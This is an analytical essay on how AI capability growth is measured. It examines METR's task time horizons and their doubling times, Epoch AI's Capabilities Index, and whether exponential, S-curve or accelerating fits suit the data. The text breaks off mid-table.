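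The same problem affects any growth rate that relies on the newest model. On the January suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes. Opus 4.6, released about ten months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every four months. If its horizon were 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be about seven months, and if it were 66 hours, only two. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, since errors in the two models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, but it shows why one model cannot establish an acceleration.

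*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) draws the same conclusion. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee could not tell whether progress had sped up or the doubling was a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR also stressed how noisy the estimate was.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The chart then had no time horizons for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models, and leaving out a record-setting model can distort a trend line as much as measuring one badly.

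### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research, which they describe in the full title as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

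Press reports on the update describe week-long tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This would be longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024, and shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023. These differences do not show that growth slowed or sped up during 2026, because the estimates use different tasks and models.

These figures are easy to mix up. The doubling time in METR's original plot was seven months, but Newsroom America gives it as four, which is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023.

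### Doublings since GPT-2

GPT-2, from February 2019, has a horizon of two seconds. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 21,600 times as long, which is 14.4 doublings in seven years. The wide interval around the 12-hour estimate matters much less here, because its lower end of 5.3 hours would be 13.2 doublings and its upper end of 66 hours would be 16.9. A horizon of one 40-hour working week would be about 16 doublings from GPT-2's.

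The number of transistors on a chip doubled about thirty times in growing from one to a billion, and it is now well past a billion. A time horizon that started at two seconds would, after thirty doublings, reach about 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work for one person. METR could not time anybody on such a task, and it would be hard to find one that a team could not divide up. The time horizon will therefore stop being measurable long before it has doubled as many times as the transistor count, which chip makers can measure at any size.

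The 14 doublings also combine two sets of measurements that are not strictly comparable. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the January suite, because doing so would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools. Instead, it combined their old estimates with the new ones from that suite. This is partly why the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days while the one since 2023 fell by a fifth. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when METR made the old estimates, so METR tested the closest available models and used the originals' release dates.

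Even within the original suite, the short tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require a model to plan, use tools and notice its own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the tasks change from one type to the other. The jump does not seem to have distorted the trend, since their backward extrapolation, which left out the short tasks, agreed with it.

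### The human testers

The vertical axis of METR's chart is human time, so the results depend on the people METR timed. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes them as an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin also criticises the tasks as unrealistic. For example, hardly any penalise mistakes, and none involves working with others.

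The sample is small. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, an average of three to four successes for each task that METR timed. The testers also do not represent programmers in general. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average.

METR says a horizon describes what a skilled person new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could do in that time. Someone who already knows the code would be much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratios held everywhere, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in maintainer time.

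That is a serious problem for using the chart to forecast which jobs AI can do, but it affects the growth rate much less. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to measure these effects in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or an educated guess. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

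ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, so the horizons of recent models are also too short and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. If researchers instead overestimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody finished, recent horizons are too long and the true doubling time is longer. This second possibility deserves attention because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite.

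Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs with time estimates by human annotators. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The annotators had underestimated how long the tasks take, particularly the easiest ones, judging by the time METR's contractors needed. This makes the weaker models look worse than they were and the growth look faster. Witkin's objection would therefore be most damaging if the bias in METR's sample differs between short and long tasks. Timing more people on long tasks would settle whether it does.

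### Success half of the time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises METR for building its tasks carefully but objects to how it turns them into a score. One task, writing a program that processes payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts nearly 24 hours on average. Marcus finds it strange to rate such a problem by the time it takes. He also finds it strange to rate an AI system by the length of the tasks it gets right only half of the time, since people rarely want software that unreliable.

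METR replies that a higher threshold would be harder to measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Broken tasks would also matter more. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% on the suite. A 50% threshold works well for comparing models because the fitted curve depends least on rare failures at that point, but it is not necessarily the right threshold for deciding whether to rely on a model.

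A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others of the same length. GPT-5's original horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks a model is good at can therefore expect a success rate well above 50% on those tasks.

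METR also publishes an 80% horizon, taken from the same fitted curve. In Kwa and colleagues' data, it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but grows at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, choosing a higher success rate shortens the measured horizon but hardly changes how fast it grows. This is a good answer to Marcus as long as the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing together.

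### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive substance loses half of its atoms in each half-life. The half-life is the 50% horizon *h*, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

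P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives t = h·log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. This model has only one free parameter, whereas METR's logistic curve also has a separate slope β for each AI model, so a simple test could show it to be wrong.

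That test requires both horizons for the same model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Opus 4.6 are METR's original estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
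|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 min | 280 min | 63 min | 0.07 |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gets steadily worse for later models. For Opus 4.5 it is more than three times too high. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon does not explain this, because even the low end of METR's original interval for Opus 4.5, 110 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still too high.

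Differences in measurement may explain some of the decline. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from March 2026, the month of METR's correction, and the others are older. A penalty that makes the fitted curves too flat also widens the gap between the two horizons. In addition, the Opus 4.6 figures come from the January suite. But the share had already fallen by more than half between o3 and Opus 4.5, both of which METR measured with the original suite before the correction.

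METR's statement that the 50% and 80% horizon trends are very similar fits the data up to early 2025 better than it fits later models. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes. Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the 80% horizon, so the slow growth may not last. Three or four noisy estimates are not enough to show that the 80% horizon will keep growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

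Ord's model also assumes that a mistake does not affect the chance of further mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports mixed evidence for this. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors made later ones more likely. When Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was allowed to reason, its accuracy stayed about the same even at the hundredth step. Models can also recover from their mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, an early GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

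The wide gap more likely arises because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. For example, half of the tasks might have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half a half-life of 10 hours, with each group following Ord's model exactly. The 50% horizon across all the tasks would then be about 44 minutes and the 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of about six to one. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the overall curve, and the thirds in GPT-5's results suggest such a mixture.

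The choice between the two curves matters most at high success rates. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's logistic curve, drawn through the published 50% and 80% horizons, gives 7 seconds. On 19-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts 31% success and Ord's model predicts 6%. METR's reluctance to publish a 99% horizon is sensible, since the figure would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

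## A single capability score, and whether its steps are equal

METR's time horizon is based on one collection of software tasks. Developers and independent testers publish results on dozens of other tests, or benchmarks, in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The trend on any one benchmark is short, because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

### Why single benchmarks run out

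OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. The newer model could gain at most 0.1 percentage points on this test, however much better it is.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. A benchmark's usable range can also be narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

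Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so models pass quickly through the middle range of scores, where a benchmark is useful. The choice of test also matters. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, so charts of the two tests would give very different impressions of how close AI is to mastering mathematics.

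### How the index joins many tests

Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It does so with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Solving for C gives C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α, which converts a score on a benchmark of known difficulty and slope into a capability.

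In an invented example, an easy benchmark has D = 130 and α = 0.1, and a hard one has D = 150 and α = 0.2. Model A has taken only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability is 130. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 73%. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 5, so B's capability is 150 + 5 = 155. B is therefore 25 points ahead of A, even though they took different tests. The formula also predicts that A would score about 2% on the hard test and B about 92% on the easy one.

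Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. This works only if enough models have taken several of the same tests. If many models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and knowing its difficulty helps to estimate the capabilities of models that took only that test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

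Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so that rise would take them two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. These times fit the one to three years that benchmarks typically last.

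One number cannot describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues read these results as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images.

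The newest, hardest benchmarks are the least certain part of the scale. Most models still score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the tests look harder than they are. This matters for a trend because the best models' positions on the scale depend on these tests.

### The zero, the unit and the latest values

The formula uses C and D only through their difference, so its predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

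On the original ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 46% higher. On the current scale, GPT-5's score is 15% higher. Because the percentage depends on the choice of scale, it is meaningless, and so is asking when the ECI will double.

The gap between the two models was 0.84 units on the old scale and is 20 points on the new one, so one old unit is about 24 points. The original values therefore convert to 125.0 for GPT-4 and 146.7 for o3. The September 2026 index, which uses newer data and a different fitting method, puts them at 126.2 and 147.1. By this check, the spacing of older models has been fairly stable, more so than METR's horizons for GPT-4 across its two task suites.

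Epoch AI publishes the scores of frontier models with 90% intervals. These are some of them, from data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
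| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals describe a model's position relative to the two fixed models, which is partly why they widen again towards the end. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, score 161.6 and 161.1, which is too close to rank them reliably. Extending the trend line gives about 168 for mid-November, with an interval of 164 to 174. According to thezvi, by late November Epoch AI rated GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

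### A straight line and an exponential

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier on the ECI has followed a roughly straight line, steeper than the one before. METR's time horizon has meanwhile grown exponentially. The two charts cover many of the same models, but a reader who saw only the first would expect steady improvement, while one who saw only the second, with minutes on the vertical axis, would expect explosive growth.

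A straight-line trend in the ECI and an exponential trend in METR's time horizon agree if the ECI tracks the logarithm of the horizon. METR's formula for the chance of success was σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. If log h is written as C and log t as D, this becomes Epoch AI's formula. METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need for it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score. In both formulas, capability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. METR then converts it back into minutes, which turns a straight line into an exponential.

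Ho and colleagues tested the connection by fitting a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models METR had measured and keeping the rest for validation. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R-squared of 0.85. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2/3.69 = 0.19, or about 4.5 points on the current scale. Epoch AI gives a rounder figure of five points per doubling. The same figure should apply to the 80% horizon for as long as it grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, as it did in Kwa and colleagues' data.

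METR's later measurements provide another check. The predictions below start from GPT-5's horizon on METR's January 2026 suite and assume that the horizon doubles with every 4.5-point increase in the capability score.

| Model | ECI | Horizon predicted from the ECI | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 126.0 | 5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 136 minutes | 121 minutes |
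| GPT-5 | 150 | starting point | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 213 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 7.7 hours | about 12 hours |

No prediction is off by more than a factor of 1.6, although the horizons span a factor of 200. Both Claude models have longer horizons than predicted from their ECI. METR's tasks are mostly software, so this may reflect the same strength in code that showed up on SWE-bench Verified.

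The time horizon jumped suddenly from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, but the ECI score rose only from 153.3 to 155.0. At 4.5 points per doubling, that difference corresponds to a horizon about 30% longer, so the index's broader set of tests gives little support for a doubling in two months.

Single benchmarks predict the horizon less well. Ho and colleagues had enough data to test 18 of them, and the median R-squared was 0.62. The R-squared for SWE-bench Verified was negative, so it predicted worse than assigning every model the average horizon. This is surprising because its subject matter is so close to that of METR's tasks, and it is a good reason to combine benchmarks.

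### Who decides that the steps are equal

The two charts contain much the same information, so the shape of AI progress depends on which vertical axis has equal steps. There is a strong case that neither axis has steps that are equal in the sense people want when they ask how fast AI is improving.

On the ECI, the logistic curve sets the size of the steps. A model that improves from 50% to 73% on some benchmark gains as much capability, by assumption, as one that improves from 88% to 95%. With the cumulative normal curve, another common choice in testing, the second improvement would count for about a fifth less than the first. The two curves are close in the middle of the range, so the choice between them would hardly change the long trend, but it could change how large the step from one model to the next appears.

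A more drastic change of scale would fit the data exactly as well. Define A = e^C for each model and B = e^D for each benchmark. The formula then becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

Replacing a capability score C with A = e^C leaves every predicted benchmark score the same. Unlike C, A has a true zero, and if C rises along a straight line, A grows exponentially. Using e^(C/10) instead, with the slopes adjusted to match, gives the same predictions but a doubling time ten times as long. Benchmark scores fit all these versions equally well, so they cannot show that capability itself grows linearly or exponentially.

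The ECI's formula partly constrains the size of its steps, because it requires a curve of the same shape, shifted and stretched, to fit every benchmark. A scale with badly uneven steps would violate this requirement if the formula still used the difference between capability and difficulty. However, real benchmarks follow the shape only roughly. Without the requirement, the scores support little more than a ranking.

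On the Elo scale for chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, whichever two players meet (leaving draws aside). In the simplest form of item response theory, all slopes are equal, so one point multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. The ECI's slopes differ, and one point multiplies the odds by 1.23 on ARC-AGI but by 1.08 on WeirdML. Equal slopes would not fully solve the problem, because winning games is more or less the same thing as being good at chess, whereas answering benchmark questions is only a sign of the abilities that people care about.

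The benchmarks also change, because researchers write new tests to separate the models of the day. The tests that measure a 2026 model therefore differ from those that measured a 2023 one. If progress slowed while newer tests became better at telling similar models apart, the slopes should account for the tests' improvement, but they do so correctly only if the logistic curve suits old and new tests alike. Some of the steeper growth since 2024 could come from this kind of change in the tests.

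### Minutes as a measure of difficulty

Task length seems to avoid these problems, because two hours are by definition twice as long as one. But converting minutes into capability is harder. The time a person needs for a task appears to rise exponentially with the task's difficulty and fall exponentially with the person's ability: time = e^(difficulty − ability).

If this is right, the exponential in METR's chart comes at least partly from how the time people need rises with task difficulty. If each step up in difficulty tripled the time a human expert needs, and AI models managed one more step each year, their time horizon would triple every year even though they improved by the same amount each year.

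In Kwa and colleagues' comparison of programmers, maintainers who knew the code were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, but few people would call them 5 to 18 times as capable. The length of a task also depends on the kind of worker doing it.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which came ten weeks later, has a horizon of about 720. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that gain of about 400 minutes would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scores five points higher than Opus 4.5, which is about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

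The exact figures are weak evidence, because the wide interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to the estimate for Opus 4.5. But the argument applies to any exponential series. If minutes measure capability linearly, each doubling adds as much capability as all the earlier growth combined, which is hard to believe.

Taking the logarithm of the horizon does not guarantee equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises very unevenly with task length, so doubling the horizon can be a small advance in one part of the range and a large one in another.

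### What can be said for each scale

The best argument for measuring capability in minutes is economic. A job that takes an expert twelve hours costs about twice as much in wages as one that takes six, so a model whose horizon doubles can attempt jobs worth about twice as much, whether or not it is twice as capable in any deeper sense. The intuition behind the Opus example may also be unreliable. People perceive brightness and loudness roughly logarithmically, and they could compress large differences in ability in the same way.

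This defence keeps the exponential by making it a claim about useful work. That claim can be doubted, because success on METR's tasks may not carry over to real jobs, but evidence can at least settle whether it does.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes its index, the ECI, as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The FAQ adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. It also says that the absolute slope of a trend is meaningless, but a change in slope is a sign of faster or slower progress.

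The claim is difficult to test because nobody has an independent measure of how impressive a gain is. Its best support is probably the link with task length. Epoch AI builds the ECI from benchmark scores, without using human working times, yet equal steps on the index correspond to multiplying those times by roughly the same factor. This would be an unlikely coincidence if the steps were very uneven. It is weaker evidence that either scale is linear in capability, because both could be distorted in the same way.

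Transistor counts need no such defence, because an engineer can count the transistors on a chip without assuming the shape of a curve, consulting results for other chips or timing professionals. A model's ECI can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models, but a chip's transistor count stays the same when new chips are released.

A transistor count does not measure how good a computer is. Each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had, just as each doubling of METR's time horizon adds as many minutes as the horizon already had. People accept these growing increments in transistors because they don't assume that twice the transistors make a computer twice as good. Read the same way, METR's chart can show exponential growth in the length of tasks. The ECI has no true zero, so doubling has no meaning on its scale, and a straight line on it cannot be a Moore's Law for capability.

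## Whether an exponential, an S-curve or an accelerating curve fits best

If growth is exponential, the ECI follows a straight line, as does METR's time horizon when plotted on a logarithmic axis. An S-curve would bend down from that line as growth slows towards a ceiling, and an accelerating curve would bend up as the doubling time shrinks. In 2026 analysts fitted all three shapes to largely the same data.

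### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The exponential 10·2^t and the logistic curves 1,000/(1 + 99·2^(−t)) and 10,000/(1 + 999·2^(−t)) all equal 10 at t = 0 and at first double at almost the same rate. The first logistic curve levels off at 1,000 and the second at 10,000.

| t | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 160 | 158 | 139 |
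| 6 | 640 | 602 | 393 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2,040 | 721 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 5,062 | 912 |

At t = 4, the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 13% below the exponential, and the one with a ceiling of 10,000 is less than 2% below it. By t = 8, the exponential is three and a half times the lower logistic. An analyst with data only up to t = 4 would need measurements accurate to a few percent to detect the lower ceiling, and even more accurate ones to detect the higher ceiling.

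METR's time horizons are typically uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. An exponential doesn't reach twice the value of the logistic curve with the same early growth until the logistic's inflection point, which here is at t = 6.6. A single horizon is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling until growth has begun to slow. Horizons from many models together give stronger evidence because their errors partly cancel, but an error that comes from the tasks affects neighbouring models in the same way and does not cancel.

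METR avoids the logistic curve both because the ceiling is uncertain and because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. The exponential is a sensible default as long as the data show no slowdown, since it has two parameters and the logistic has three. In February 2026, however, Ge and colleagues argued that the data already showed one.

### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They interpret the fast growth since the first reasoning models as the nearly straight middle of the curve, around its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

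The fit minimizes squared errors in minutes, so the newest models dominate it. Its mean squared error of 27 means a typical error of about 5 minutes, which is 3% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon but about 150 times GPT-2's 2-second horizon. The same weighting explains why METR's exponential looks so bad by comparison. Its mean squared error of 340 could come entirely from missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 71 minutes while matching the other 14 models exactly. That is a factor of 1.4, well within METR's usual uncertainty.

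A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated from models released near that point. tdo lists horizons of 92 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

The logistic curve can also be roughly checked against earlier models. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. A logistic curve that passes through that point and has a ceiling of 200 minutes doubles about every three months in its early part. It puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at less than a minute, compared with METR's estimate of about 4 minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a hundredth of a second. These errors are tiny in minutes, but they mean that the curve describes only about the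 last year of a nearly seven-year series.

Later models are a better test. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the fit, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives its horizon on the same task suite as 4 hours and 50 minutes, 45% above the curve's ceiling. METR published this estimate in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The estimate alone could not refute the curve, because its interval extended down to 110 minutes, which is below the ceiling.

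The models of 2026 refuted the S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025. METR's January suite raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, and raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about 310 minutes, or a little over 5 hours. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is just above the adjusted ceiling. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, but its inflection point cannot have been in June 2025.

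### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability is what a model gains from its size, data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability is zero for models that developers did not train to reason. Both change with the release date. The hypothesis is that base ability grew exponentially and then began to level off because further scaling cost too much, while a new technique, reasoning, kept total ability growing.

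Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the two components: logistic curves, exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials. They fitted these to the models' successes and failures on METR's tasks. With logistic components, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The errors, measured on the horizons in minutes, were as follows:

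| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows that this ranking means little. The two-part exponential model turns into a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve, but its error is eight times as large. This is probably because each method minimizes something different. METR's minimizes errors in log horizons, the simple S-curve's minimizes errors in minutes, and the two-part models' are tuned to predict success on tasks. Ge and colleagues add that their two-part models have more parameters.

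They support the model with a theorem about products of S-curves. Suppose that k technologies follow logistic curves with inflection points spaced α apart, where α is at least 2, and that capability is their product:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

While x is below zero, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). Between zero and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and its growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. With three technologies (k = 3), for example, the rate starts at 3 and drops by about 1 whenever one of them levels off. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter and 1, so growth is nearly over.

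The theorem does not quite describe the fitted model, because it leaves out the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term. A pure product of S-curves can only slow down on a logarithmic axis, since the logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, and so does a sum of such logarithms. METR's series got steeper, and the fitted model can reproduce this only because the "1 +" lets reasoning start from almost nothing and then multiply the total.

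Ge and colleagues are right on the more general point that an exponential made up of successive S-curves lasts only as long as new S-curves keep arriving. In 1975 Moore similarly broke chip growth down into separate contributions, and the one from clever design was running out. Ge and colleagues conclude that the future of the trend depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which curve fitting cannot determine. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the goal stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

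The two-part model is much harder to refute than the simple curve, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and earlier releases cannot show which of the two fits better. The model predicts that the horizon will grow less than twofold after June 2026, apart from any further gains in base ability. This is because the factor 1 + γ₂ · reasoning can no longer double once reasoning ability is halfway to its ceiling.

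METR's November update counts against this, since Newsroom America reports continued exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check. However, METR changed its tasks again for that update. The ECI provides a second test, with one doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 4.5 points. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra (September) and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol (July). Astra is about three points above the June record, still within the two-part model's limit. If the ECI's straight-line trend continues, the line will be about seven points above its June value by early December. Models released around the end of 2026 are therefore the first that could rule out the predicted plateau on this index.

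### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a broader comparison, with four measures of capability and eight curves. Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. The third was an index of mathematics tests, which ranged from school competition problems to the research-level questions of FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems. In the formulas, t is the time since the first observation:

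| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning and other models | Constant for each type, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
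| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises |
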